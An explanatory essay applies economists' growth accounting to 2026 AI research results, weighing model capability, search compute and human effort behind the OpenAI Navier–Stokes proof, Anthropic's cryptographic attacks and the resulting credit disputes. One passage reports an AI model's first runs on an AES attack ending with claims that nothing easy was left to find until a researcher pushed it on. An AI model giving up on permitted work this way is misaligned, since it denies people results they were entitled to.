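# Decomposing AI research achievements into model capability, search compute and human effort

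## What does it mean to split an AI research result into its inputs?

Growth accounting is a method economists devised to split the growth of a country's output into parts due to the growth of each measured input, plus a remainder. When a country produces more than it did twenty years earlier, part of the increase comes from extra machines, part from extra workers, and the rest from whatever lets the same machines and workers produce more. Similarly, an AI research result such as a new theorem or a broken cipher depends on a trained model, computation and the work of several people, and all three tend to grow together.

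A good example is the proof OpenAI announced in September 2026 that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. In the proof, a fluid that starts out smooth reaches unbounded speed in a finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years and carried a $1 million prize. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) ranked the proof well above anything an AI model had proved before.

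OpenAI's own account, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), is consistent with three explanations of the result. It may have come from a better model, since the system ran on an unreleased one "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, the company's previous best. It may have come from search, since about 10,000 copies of the model worked at once for 88 hours and wrote some 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Or it may have come from expert help, since OpenAI's staff picked the problems, gave different versions of the question to different groups of agents and passed the best ideas between groups.

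These readings are compatible, since all of this happened, but they lead to different predictions. Suppose a mathematics department has a subscription to a public model and a few thousand dollars to spend. If the model mattered most, the department can expect comparable results soon after a model that strong goes on sale. If search mattered most, it has to wait for prices to fall a long way, because OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). If the staff's choices mattered most, neither a new model nor cheaper computation will be enough without people who can make such choices.

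### The inputs

Model capability is the hardest input to define, because nobody observes a model working with no budget. Here it means what a trained model achieves with a stated budget of computation and human help. The mathematician Terence Tao has warned against treating AI capability as a single quantity. He argues that what a tool can do varies by several orders of magnitude, depending on the resources and assistance it gets and how people report the results. He compares this to the International Mathematical Olympiad, where students have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems a day, using pen and paper and without contacting one another. With a week and a library, the same students would score higher without being any better at mathematics, so a score measures ability only because the rules fix everything else.

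Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers can use it to improve a system's outputs after training. Researchers count it in tokens, dollars or arithmetic operations, and the choice of unit matters because a token from a large model takes more computation than a token from a small one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which models AI systems that help build better AI systems, multiplies raw inference compute by an efficiency term and treats the product, "effective" inference compute, as the input. A decomposition can use effective compute in this way, or it can use raw compute and leave efficiency gains in the remainder, but doing both would count the same gains twice.

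Search breadth is the number of separate attempts, agents or candidate solutions that a system tries on a problem or set of problems. Increasing breadth is one way to use inference compute, since total compute equals the number of attempts times the compute per attempt. A billion tokens could be divided into ten long attempts or ten thousand short ones. Breadth is difficult for outsiders to observe. Tao (2026) describes a strong reporting bias against negative results, since a company or individual whose tool makes no progress on an open problem has little reason to announce it. One published success may therefore come from a large number of attempts, most of them uncounted, and anyone who ignores those attempts will attribute the success to the model.

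Elicitation labour is human work that gets more out of a given model. It covers choosing and framing problems, prompting, building tools, steering and checking. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) records this work in unusual detail. Researchers wanted a better attack on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The model's first runs ended with messages that nothing easy was left to find. One researcher then wrote to the model that models tend to think the problem impossible and need a good amount of prompting, after which it began to search for new ideas. Three more substantive prompts followed over the next three days. Once the model had its attack, researchers spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to check it and writing the paper. A total of the hours worked would hide the fact that a few minutes of typing seem to have decided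 whether the model made a serious attempt.

### The equation

Let Y be the output, for instance the number of problems solved from a fixed list. Let C be inference compute and L elicitation labour. The usual starting point, which Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, traces to a 1957 paper by the economist Robert Solow, is

Y = A · F(C, L)

F is a production function, a rule that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. A is a multiplier for everything else. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, ln Y = ln A + ln F(C, L), and the rate of change of a logarithm is a growth rate. The change in ln F has one part that comes from the change in C and another that comes from the change in L, which gives

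growth of Y = a × (growth of C) + b × (growth of L) + growth of A

The weights a and b are elasticities. Each is the percentage change in output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. For compute, a = (∂Y/∂C) × (C/Y). If a is 0.5, 1% more compute produces 0.5% more results, and quadrupling compute doubles them.

The accountant measures the growth of Y, C and L, finds values for a and b, and subtracts to get the growth of A, which nobody measures directly. This remainder is called the Solow residual. The level of A is total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of all measured inputs combined. A reflects more than model capability, since a better scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, steps and retries) or an easier set of problems also raises it. Any error in counting the inputs also affects A, and economists have argued for seventy years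 about what the residual contains.

Putting A in front of F assumes that an improvement raises output by the same proportion whatever the mix of compute and labour, which economists call Hicks neutrality. A better model might instead make each unit of compute more effective without changing the human work. Hulten shows that the residual then equals the growth in the effectiveness of compute multiplied by compute's elasticity. The residual still measures a change in TFP, but its size depends on how strongly output responds to compute as well as on how much the model improved.

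The equation also describes only changes, and a single theorem has no growth rate. To split the Navier–Stokes proof into its inputs, one has to compare the system that found it with another that would have been less likely to find it, and the answer depends on which other system one picks.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI laboratory's results rise 20-fold over some period while its compute rises 16-fold and its expert hours 2-fold. For changes this large, we must also assume that the elasticities stay constant, so that Y = A · C^a · L^b. If the compute elasticity is 0.5 and the labour elasticity is 0.3, compute accounts for a factor of 16^0.5 = 4 and labour for a factor of 2^0.3 = 1.23. Together they account for a factor of 4.9, leaving a residual of 20 / 4.9, or about 4.1. Because the factors multiply, calculating their percentage shares requires logarithms.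 Compute's share, for example, is ln 4 / ln 20, or 46 percent.

| | Growth | Factor explained, compute elasticity 0.5 | Share of log growth | Factor explained, compute elasticity 0.7 | Share of log growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 16-fold | 4.0 | 46% | 7.0 | 65% |
| Expert hours | 2-fold | 1.23 | 7% | 1.23 | 7% |
| Residual | | 4.1 | 47% | 2.3 | 28% |
| Results | 20-fold | 20 | 100% | 20 | 100% |

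The right-hand side of the table keeps the same laboratory, results and bills but raises the compute elasticity from 0.5 to 0.7, which lowers the residual from 4.1 to 2.3. Each further increase of 0.1 in the elasticity moves about nine percentage points from the residual to compute. At an elasticity of about 1.0, the residual disappears. The elasticity could be that high if the results are separate problems of similar difficulty, because twice the compute might well solve twice as many.

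The difference looks even bigger when the residual is expressed as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to rise to match the effect of an improvement. With an elasticity of 0.5, the residual of 4.1 is equivalent to a 16-fold increase in compute. With 0.7, the residual of 2.3 is equivalent to about a 3.4-fold increase. A forecaster who expects the laboratory to quadruple its compute next year, with the same model and staff, should expect twice as many results with the lower elasticity and 2.6 times as many with the higher. If the laboratory instead repeats its past improvement in A and buys no more compute, the lower elasticity gives the larger forecast, 4.1 times as many results compared with 2.3 times.

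### Where the elasticities come from

For a national economy, economists mostly infer elasticities from prices. If a firm in a competitive market hires labour until the last hour adds as much to revenue as it costs in wages, the marginal product of labour equals the wage divided by the price of the output. Labour's elasticity then equals wages as a share of the value of output, which national accounts record. Barro (1998) explains in *Notes on Growth Accounting* that economists use factor prices because the accounting needs marginal products, which nobody can observe.

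Under a second assumption, constant returns to scale, doubling every input doubles the output. Payments to the inputs then equal the value of the output, so the shares add to one and an input's share of costs equals its share of revenue. Hulten points out that the residual does not strictly require this assumption, provided there is an independent measure of the return to capital. The elasticities of 0.5 and 0.3 in the example add to 0.8, which is allowed and means that doubling both compute and staff less than doubles the results.

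AI research offers no such prices. Nobody sells theorems in a competitive market, and the compute often has no public price either. The software developer Simon Willison noted that the cost structure of OpenAI's internal model is unknown. He could say only that the 300 billion tokens spent on all the problems the company attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public rates. Some inputs, such as earlier published research, are free. Anthropic's model also found an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, that built on years of such research. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a commentary by an outside cryptographer, the attack extends well-known tools and does not invent fundamentally new mathematics.

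Using cost shares as elasticities assumes that the last dollar of compute and the last dollar of salary bought equal progress. There is no reason to think Anthropic had balanced its spending on the HAWK attack this way, or was trying to. It put the attack at roughly $100,000 of compute at its own list prices, plus one researcher working with the model over a week. If that week is valued at $10,000 (a guess), compute makes up 91 percent of the cost. Under the equal-progress assumption, elasticities of 0.91 and 0.09 would shrink the residual in the 20-fold example to a factor of 1.5, or 14 percent of the growth.

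Another method estimates the elasticities by regressing the growth of output on the growth of inputs. Barro notes that errors in measuring the inputs distort the estimates, and that the regression attributes improvements in technology to inputs that happen to grow at the same time. The second problem is severe in AI because laboratories tend to give their newest models their largest budgets. A regression across model releases would therefore attribute to compute much of what the models contributed.

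*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) studied people doing consulting, data analysis and management tasks with AI help. It estimated how fast task times fell from year to year and how fast they fell with the compute used to train the models, then attributed the difference to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same performance with less computation. Compute accounted for 56 percent of the time saved and algorithmic progress for 44 percent, which the study calls "effectively the Solow residual of AI production". The compute share seems open to challenge, because it is too high if models with more training compute also had better algorithms. The 44 percent also includes time saved by users learning to work with the tools. The study covers only training compute, so it does not show how much a laboratory gains by running a finished model for longer.

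The remaining option is to run experiments. Testing one model on the same set of problems at several compute budgets, with the same human help each time, measures the compute elasticity directly. Varying the human help while keeping the budget fixed measures the labour elasticity.

### Accounting, causation and credit

Accounting describes what grew together and with what weights, while causation concerns what would have happened without a given input. People often confuse the two. Hulten illustrates the difference with the United States between 1948 and 1966. Output grew by 4.15 percent a year and the residual by 1.42 percent, so the conventional account assigns 34 percent of growth to technical change. But better technology raises output, which pays for more investment in machines. When Hulten counted those induced machines as an effect of technology, its share rose to 64 percent. The conventional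 residual was still a valid measure of the shift in the production function, but it did not measure how much growth would have been lost had technology stood still.

The same thing happened inside OpenAI's project, over days instead of decades. OpenAI says it started the effort partly because of the jump in its new model's performance. When the agents unexpectedly solved a related problem about the Euler equations (the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity), staff moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes. Much of the compute was therefore added because the model was doing well. Growth accounting would still count that compute as a separate input, while a causal analysis would attribute a good part of it to the model. Barro calls growth accounting a "preliminary step" that is particularly useful when the causes of input growth are largely independent of the causes of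 technological change, which they clearly were not in this project.

A causal question must also specify what would have been different. There would have been no proof without a model, without compute or without someone to pose the problem, so each input is in that sense responsible for all of it, and these shares cannot add up to 100 percent. Asking what would have happened if OpenAI had used its previous model, or if it had spent a tenth as much, gives a more useful answer.

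Much of the press coverage was about who deserved credit. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved. It later traced the rumours to Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had in fact solved a version of the Euler problem. OpenAI acknowledged that they had solved it first and denied having seen their work, though it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* describes the dispute over credit, while Axios saw the core issue as whether researchers can safely use the big laboratories' tools on unpublished discoveries.

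The rumour shows how the questions of accounting, causation and credit differ. It cost nothing and would not appear in a growth account. It may have had a large causal effect, at least on the timing, since OpenAI started work the day it heard. Mathematicians will have to decide by their own customs whether the people behind the rumour deserve any recognition for OpenAI's proof, because estimating an elasticity can't answer that. Measurement can help with accounting and causation, and only those two matter from here on.

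## What did economists find in the Solow residual?

When economists first applied this method to a whole country, the residual made up most of the growth. Robert Solow's *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function* (1957) covered the private non-farm economy of the United States from 1909 to 1949. Output per hour worked roughly doubled, from 62 cents to $1.28 at constant prices. Solow calculated that the production function had shifted upwards by a factor of 1.81. Dividing the 1949 figure by 1.81 gives about 70 cents, an estimate of what an hour's work would have produced with the capital of 1949 and the technology of 1909. Extra capital per hour therefore explained about 8 of the 65 cents of growth, or one eighth, and the residual was the other seven eighths.

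The exact fraction depends on the order of the calculation. Solow in effect added capital first. If he had added technology first, the same capital would have contributed 15 cents, because the economy would have made better use of each machine, and the residual's share would have been 77 percent. A more important limit is that he studied output per hour, which leaves out growth from people working more hours in total. Similarly, a claim that better models produced seven eighths of the growth in results per expert hour would leave out whatever a laboratory gained by hiring more experts.

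Solow used "technical change" as shorthand for any shift in the production function, including shifts caused by better schooling among workers. Abramovitz (1956), in *Resource and Output Trends in the United States Since 1870*, had found a similar result over a longer period. Between the decade 1869–78 and the decade 1944–53, net output per person roughly quadrupled. Labour and capital per person, combined using weights from the 1920s, rose by only 14 percent. With weights from the 1870s, they rose by 44 percent, but output per unit of input still rose by 175 percent. Because economists knew little about why productivity rises, Abramovitz called its large contribution to growth "some sort of measure of our ignorance" about the causes of growth.

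He also suspected that the usual statistics missed some inputs. Fewer teenagers and old men were working, so the average hour of labour had probably become more productive, and spending on health, education and research raised later output without counting as investment. An AI laboratory makes a similar omission if it counts only the tokens and staff hours of a successful run. The residual, A, then includes the contributions of the tools it built beforehand and the failed runs it learned from.

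### Measuring the residual away

Jorgenson and Griliches argued in *The Explanation of Productivity Change* (1967) that growth in inputs would explain nearly all growth in output if statisticians measured both correctly. They started from conventional figures for the US private economy between 1945 and 1965, in which output grew by 3.49 percent a year and the residual by 1.60 percent. They then removed what they considered errors, one at a time.

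| Correction, added to those above it | Residual, percent a year | Share of output growth explained by inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.60 | 52% |
| Combine different goods, and labour with capital, using their shares of total value | 1.49 | 54% |
| Use better price indexes for buildings, equipment and inventories | 1.41 | 61% |
| Count the hours that people and machines worked | 0.96 | 72% |
| Weight each type of capital by its rental value | 0.58 | 83% |
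| Weight workers by the pay associated with their schooling | 0.10 | 97% |

The price correction was needed because the official price index for construction tracked the cost of a builder's labour and materials instead of the price of the finished building. If builders become more efficient, such an index rises too fast, and the statistics understate how much was built. The rental correction was needed because a machine and a plot of land with the same purchase price don't provide the same services each year. The machine wears out, so its annual rental must be higher, and it should count for more in current production. The conventional figures also counted all workers equally, whatever their schooling, although in 1963 a man with four years of college earned nearly four times as much as one with less than five years of school.

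Jorgenson and Griliches argued that an adjustment for quality is legitimate only if it rests on independent evidence, such as the relative wages of workers with different schooling. An economist who instead infers the quality of new machines from the productivity growth that followed their installation only relabels that growth as growth in inputs, so productivity growth disappears by definition. The same rule applies to "effective" compute in AI. A laboratory that converts raw tokens into effective tokens using the results it wants to explain will always find a residual of zero.

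Edward Denison, an economist at the Brookings Institution, had estimated productivity's contribution at 1.37 percentage points a year for 1950–62. His 1969 reply, *Some Major Issues in Productivity Analysis*, attributed part of the difference between that figure and 0.10 to the choice of dates. The end of wartime price controls distorted measured output between 1945 and 1948, and starting in 1945 gave the lowest possible figure. The same series showed productivity growing by 0.74 percent a year from 1948 to 1965 and by 0.30 percent a year from 1950 to 1962. AI comparisons are open to the same problem, because a laboratory can usually choose which earlier model or month to measure progress from.

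Most of the gap remained after Denison adjusted the two estimates to cover the same period, and its largest cause was the adjustment for how intensively firms used their capital. Jorgenson and Griliches had no direct measure of this, so they used data on how much manufacturers ran their electric motors and made the strong assumption that capital use in the rest of the economy followed the same trend. Denison also objected that they had counted indirect business taxes as income from capital. This raised capital's weight from about 29 to 36 percent, which made the residual smaller because capital was growing faster than labour.

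The two sides moved closer over the next few years. According to Ramey (2021), in *The Evolution of the Measurement of Productivity*, the 1972 reply to Denison revised the original estimates towards his and gave productivity a much larger part of output growth, though the argument over capital continued. Griliches (1988), in *Hedonic Price Indexes and the Measurement of Capital and Productivity*, reviewed the criticisms again, especially those of the utilisation adjustment, and still agreed with the main argument of the original paper. That seems fair, because the idea that careful measurement of inputs makes the residual a good deal smaller has survived, even though the claim that it was almost zero has not. Government statisticians now measure inputs this way.

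### The US accounts today

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) and the Bureau of Labor Statistics compile the current US production accounts using methods developed from the 1967 paper. BEA (2026) reports that US output grew by an average of 2.33 percent a year between 1997 and 2024. Capital contributed 1.10 percentage points, labour 0.58 and TFP 0.65. The residual is about 28 percent of growth, well above the 1967 paper's 3 percent. It is far below Solow's seven eighths, although his figure is not directly comparable because it referred to output per hour.

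Some of the difference comes from counting more things as capital. The accounts now treat software and R&D as assets, and these contribute 0.33 points a year. Solow's capital stock included neither, so his method would have left their effect in the residual. BEA also separates workers with a college degree from those without, and finds that college graduates account for all the growth that came from labour.

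The remaining residual varies widely across industries. Makers of computers and electronic products accounted for more than a quarter of all TFP growth but only about 1.5 percent of the value of output. Measured TFP in construction fell, and economists still disagree about whether builders became less efficient or whether regulation or faulty statistics explain the decline. BEA suspects that some of the apparent growth in real estate reflects a mismatch between the prices used for housing services and those used for the buildings that supply them. An average residual for AI research could likewise come mostly from one kind of problem, such as problems whose answers a computer can check.

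### Singapore, measured twice

The argument over the residual in the United States was mainly about past growth, but in East Asia it became an argument about future growth. Alwyn Young's *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1995) examined four fast-growing economies there. Singapore's output grew by about 8.7 percent a year between 1966 and 1990, while its capital grew by 11.5 percent a year and its labour, adjusted for schooling and other characteristics, by 5.7 percent. Capital and labour each earned roughly half of national income, so together they accounted for about 8.6 percentage points of annual growth (half of 11.5 plus half of 5.7). That left little for TFP growth, which Young put at 0.2 percent a year. In the other three economies, TFP grew by around 2 percent a year.

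In *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* (1994), Paul Krugman used earlier work by Young and others to argue that growth driven by rising inputs had to slow. The employed share of Singapore's population had risen from 27 to 51 percent, and investment had risen from 11 percent of output to more than 40. Neither could double again. Adding capital alone would bring diminishing returns, since with an output elasticity of one half, doubling the capital stock raises output by only 41 percent. The same reasoning applies to AI research if larger budgets produced most of its recent gains, because budgets cannot grow faster than the rest of the economy forever.

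In *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?* (2002), Chang-Tai Hsieh challenged the premise. He used what capital and labour earned, rather than their quantities, to estimate that Singapore's TFP had grown by about 2 percent a year.

Both methods start from one accounting identity, in which the value of output equals the payments to the inputs that produced it:

Y = wL + rK

Here w is the wage and r the rental price of capital, both measured in units of output. If s_L and s_K are the shares of income going to labour and capital, taking growth rates and rearranging gives

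growth of Y − s_L × (growth of L) − s_K × (growth of K) = s_L × (growth of w) + s_K × (growth of r)

The left side is the ordinary residual, and the right side is the average growth of wages and rentals. Jorgenson and Griliches had shown that the two are equivalent whenever the identity holds. An economy that gets more output from the same inputs has more to pay out, so wages or rentals must rise.

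The two methods gave different residuals mainly because they implied different trends in the return to capital. In Young's figures, output per unit of labour grew by 3 percent a year, so if the income shares stayed constant, wages must have grown by 3 percent too. But capital grew 2.8 percent a year faster than output, so its rental price must have fallen by 2.8 percent a year, roughly halving by 1990. Averaging +3 and −2.8 with equal weights gives a residual of about 0.1 percent a year, which matches Young's figure apart from rounding. Hsieh found no such fall in market returns to capital. If we replace the −2.8 with zero, the residual rises to 1.5 percent a year.

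Hsieh concluded that Singapore's national accounts had overstated investment. Young disputed Hsieh's calculations, and market interest rates may be a poor guide to what machines and buildings earned. Singapore's growth has since slowed, as Krugman expected, but that can't settle the dispute, because growth tends to slow as countries catch up with the richest economies, regardless of what drove it.

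An AI laboratory could still use the comparison to check for bad data. Suppose the prices of compute and expert time stay flat while the cost of solving problems of a given difficulty halves. With constant returns to scale, A must have doubled. If the laboratory's token counts imply a much smaller improvement, either the counts or the costs are wrong.

### Technology that arrives inside new machines

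The standard equation treats technology as improving all inputs at once, including old ones, but much technology reaches a firm only through new equipment. A firm has to buy a faster computer to benefit from it, for example. Economists call such progress embodied technical change. In *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change* (1997), Jeremy Greenwood, Zvi Hercowitz and Per Krusell measured it through prices. Adjusted for quality, the price of equipment relative to consumer goods fell by about 3 percent a year in the postwar United States. Using a model in which firms buy more equipment as it gets cheaper, they attributed close to 60 percent of the growth in output per hour to embodied technical change.

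The estimate depends on how economists measure output. Charles Hulten's *Growth Accounting When Technical Change Is Embodied in Capital* (1992) had attributed only about 20 percent of the residual to embodied change. Much of the difference arises because Hulten adjusted both output and capital for quality. If statisticians miss an improvement in computers, they understate both the computers that firms use and the computers that factories produce, and the two errors partly offset each other in the residual. Jorgenson and Griliches showed that in steady growth the net error equals the error in investment prices multiplied by the difference between capital's share of income and investment's share of output. With a capital share of one third and an investment share of one fifth, a 3-point error in prices changes the residual by 0.4 points. Greenwood and his co-authors measured output in units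 of consumption, so in their account nothing offsets the error in capital. They also counted the extra investment that cheaper equipment induced, which Hulten did not.

Economists who study AI must also choose where to record an improvement. In *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) divide the economy into an upstream sector that creates software and other knowledge and a downstream sector that uses it. They count better methods of making software as TFP upstream, and the use of those methods by other firms as extra capital downstream. By this accounting, software contributed half of the 2 percent annual growth in US business labour productivity between 2017 and 2024. Similarly, a stronger AI model is a productivity gain for the laboratory that trained it but a purchased input for a mathematics department that subscribes to it, so the two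 could report very different residuals from the same improvement.

### Idle machines and busy ones

During a recession, firms keep machines they aren't using and staff who have little to do. The accounts still record them as inputs, so the residual falls even though technology hasn't worsened. In the recovery, output rises faster than recorded inputs, so productivity appears to surge.

Denison's figures show how much differences in demand can distort comparisons between short periods. His unadjusted estimates had productivity contributing 1.93 points a year in 1950–55 and only 0.97 in 1955–62, an apparent fall of about half. After he adjusted for differences in demand between the first and last years of each period, the figures were 1.54 and 1.31. The adjustment barely changed the estimate for the full twelve years, from 1.37 to 1.41.

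Economists have since found better corrections. Susanto Basu, John Fernald and Miles Kimball, in *Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?* (2006), used changes in hours per worker as a sign of how hard firms were working their staff and equipment. Their corrected residual varied much less from year to year than the uncorrected one.

The 1967 electric-motor adjustment raised a harder problem because it covered only the long-run trend in machine use, not the changes during recessions. If a factory learns to run its machines for two shifts instead of one, the change can be counted as more capital or as better use of the same capital. Jorgenson and Griliches counted it as more capital. Together with a correction for the length and intensity of people's working hours, their adjustment removed 0.45 points a year from the residual. The same choice arises when an AI company writes software that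 keeps its chips busy for more of the day. The improvement counts as extra compute if the accountant measures tokens, and as a rise in A if the accountant measures chips owned.

### Market power

Wage and profit shares can stand in for elasticities only if firms sell at marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. As Dhawan and Gerdes (1997) point out, any departure from Solow's assumptions adds measurement error to the residual. Robert Hall's *The Relation between Price and Marginal Cost in U.S. Industry* (1988) examined the case where firms don't sell at marginal cost.

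Suppose a firm charges 20 percent more than marginal cost and pays 60 percent of its revenue in wages. Each hour of labour then adds more to the value of output than it costs in wages, and the true labour elasticity is 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72. If a new government contract leads the firm to increase its hours by 5 percent, output rises by 3.6 percent. A growth accountant who uses the wage share of 0.6 credits labour with 3 percent and records the other 0.6 percent as productivity growth. Hall tested for such markups by checking whether the residual moved with military spending and world oil prices, which shouldn't affect how well American factories turn inputs into output. In his data it did, and he inferred that many industries charged prices far above marginal cost.

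Others accepted the correlation but doubted the explanation. If firms work their existing staff harder when orders come in, the residual will rise with military spending even under perfect competition. Basu and Fernald's *Returns to Scale in U.S. Production* (1997) also found that much of the evidence for large mark-ups depended on how researchers measured output and combined industries. Hall's partial remedy was to weight each input by its share of costs instead of revenue. This removes the bias from monopoly profit if returns to scale are constant, but it requires a good estimate of what capital costs.

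Market power could also change the conclusion about Singapore. Young gave capital a weight of about one half because that was its share of income. If some of that income was monopoly profit and capital's true elasticity was one third, the same growth rates would leave a residual of about 1.1 percent a year instead of 0.2. Similarly, the list prices behind Anthropic's cost figure for the HAWK attack may include a large margin, so a cost share based on them could overstate how much compute contributed.

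### The accounting-identity objection

All the criticisms so far assume that an aggregate production function exists and that economists have measured it badly. Anwar Shaikh disputed this in *Laws of Production and Laws of Algebra* (1974). Economists had been reassured by how well the simple function Y = A · K^a · L^(1−a) fitted national data, but Shaikh argued that the fit followed from algebra.

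The argument starts from the identity that connects Young's method with Hsieh's. Output measured in money always equals wages plus profits, whatever the technology. If the shares of wages and profits stay constant over time, output growth equals the growth of capital and labour plus the growth of profit rates and wages, all weighted by those shares. Adding this up over the years produces exactly the function above, with the capital share as the exponent a and past weighted growth in wages and profit rates as A. The derivation doesn't involve engineering, competition or marginal products. To illustrate this, Shaikh invented data whose points spelled HUMBUG on a graph, gave them constant income shares and showed that Solow's procedure fitted them almost perfectly.

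Solow answered in the same year that he had never offered the fit as a test. His method separates the two sources of growth by assuming that wages and profits reflect marginal products. A real test would estimate the function from quantities alone and then compare the estimated elasticities with the income shares. When he tried this on the HUMBUG data with a steady time trend, the function fitted very badly. Shaikh replied that a more flexible trend would restore the fit.

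Jesus Felipe and John McCombie extended the criticism in a series of papers and in *The Aggregate Production Function and the Measurement of Technical Change* (2013). They simulated firms whose physical technology they had chosen, converted output into money using a mark-up on costs and ran the standard regression. The estimates matched the income shares, not the true elasticities. This happens because a whole economy's output consists of thousands of different goods that can only be added together using prices, and the money value of output equals wages plus profits by an accounting identity.

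This objection seems right about regressions on money values, where a good fit is no evidence that the elasticities describe technology. It weakens growth accounting less, because growth accounting never depended on a good fit. Jorgenson and Griliches stated that their index measures a shift in the production function only if price ratios equal the corresponding ratios of marginal products. Because of the identity, money data alone can't confirm that condition, so support for it has to come from elsewhere, such as physical measurements or experiments.

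### Which problems carry over to AI

The identity problem mostly does not carry over to AI research if researchers count results in physical terms. The number of problems solved from a fixed list doesn't have to equal the sum of payments to compute and staff, so a relationship between problems solved and tokens spent is a real finding. The identity problem would return if they valued each proof at its production cost or measured a laboratory's output by its revenue.

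Idle capacity is also less of a problem, because AI companies record tokens as their systems produce them, whereas economists had to estimate machine use from data on electric motors. Tokens also don't require estimates of depreciation, which Denison and his opponents debated at length. Market power matters only when researchers infer elasticities from prices, and an experiment that varies the compute budget can estimate them without prices.

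The problem of missing inputs applies fully to AI research, and it is probably worse there than in national accounts. Statistical agencies publish their methods and revise their figures for decades, whereas AI companies choose what to disclose about failed attempts and staff time. The problem of embodied progress also applies, because new models tend to arrive together with new chips and scaffolds.

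AI researchers have one large advantage over Solow. His 70 cents was an estimate of what the 1909 economy would have produced with 1949's capital, which nobody could observe. A laboratory that has kept its old model can give it this year's compute budget and the same human help, then count how many problems it solves.

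## What went into the AI mathematics results of 2026, and what came out?

Outsiders cannot run that test on the most famous AI results of 2026, because none of the models behind them was on general sale at the time. They have to work from what the companies chose to publish. The table lists the known inputs for four results in mathematics and theoretical computer science and for the attack on the HAWK signature scheme.

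| Result | Model | Compute or cost | Agents or attempts | Human role | Not disclosed or not counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK attack, July | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 60 hours, about $100,000 | One target | One researcher | Cost of any targets that held out |
| Navier–Stokes, September | Unreleased OpenAI model | About 130 billion tokens, "millions of dollars" | About 10,000 agents for 88 hours, then 17 hours of formal verification | Staff chose problems, moved agents and passed on ideas | Staff hours, exact cost |
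| 372 problems, October | Unreleased OpenAI model | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro compute per result | Mostly one agent per result, about 4,000 problems posed | Staff chose the problems | Prompts for all but ten results |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, November | Non-public Anthropic model in a startup's system | Proof found on the third day of a run | Unknown | Experts studied the proof | Run time alone does not reveal compute |
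| Riemann hypothesis, November | Internal Claude models (Anthropic) | Unknown | Unknown | One Anthropic mathematician | Compute used |

### The Navier–Stokes proof

Details in OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes run make the model's contribution harder to isolate. The company had been training the model since 28 August and was still training it when the 88-hour run began on 1 September. Partway through the run, staff switched the agents to a further-trained version. The agents could also run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

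OpenAI staff stepped in several times. After nearly 100 agents solved the related Euler problem in about 50 hours, or 5,000 agent-hours, OpenAI gave their solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes, which used up to 880,000 agent-hours (fewer if some joined late). Staff later used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received this help. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026), OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compared his team to "a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups". GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model, then spent 17 hours on a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

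One possible input came from outside OpenAI. According to *A Modest Proposal*, a blog post about the dispute over credit, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on Navier–Stokes for a year with some help from AI agents. Scientific American reported Buckmaster's allegation that rumours of their method reached OpenAI and that researchers there finished the work with a single prompt. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied that the pair's work had influenced the company's and said its model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's proof for the full Navier–Stokes problem did follow a method similar to the pair's, although the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the approaches "appear to be different".

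OpenAI's published account describes several rounds of instructions, which is hard to reconcile with a single prompt. But the split between model capability, search compute and human effort depends more on how much OpenAI learned from the rumour about other mathematicians' work. OpenAI says it concentrated on Navier–Stokes because of its success with Euler, whereas The Straits Times reported that OpenAI acknowledged focusing on the problem after hearing that other mathematicians were exploring similar research.

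If the rumour only prompted OpenAI to start, Buckmaster and Alpöge's year of work was not an input to its proof. If the rumour pointed to the right problem or method, it saved OpenAI part of the search, and leaving it out would wrongly credit the model with that saving. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in November the pair announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result of their own. This shows that their approach was productive, but not what OpenAI knew in September.

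### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

In October, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 problems. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average compute at the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of its chatbot that spends longer on each answer. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate very roughly that this is 1 to 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000.

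The Navier–Stokes proof therefore used between 6,500 and 130,000 times as many tokens as an average October result. The model was apparently the same one or a later version of it. The two releases don't give a reliable compute elasticity, because the problems differed as well as the budgets.

At least one result also took much longer than the average. The Riemann zeta function has zeros whose positions determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and the Riemann hypothesis is that all the important ones lie on a single line. One October paper was the first to exclude zeros from a whole strip at either edge of the region where they could lie. OpenAI says this result did not come from its standard procedure, from which Leech and colleagues infer that it needed much more than three hours.

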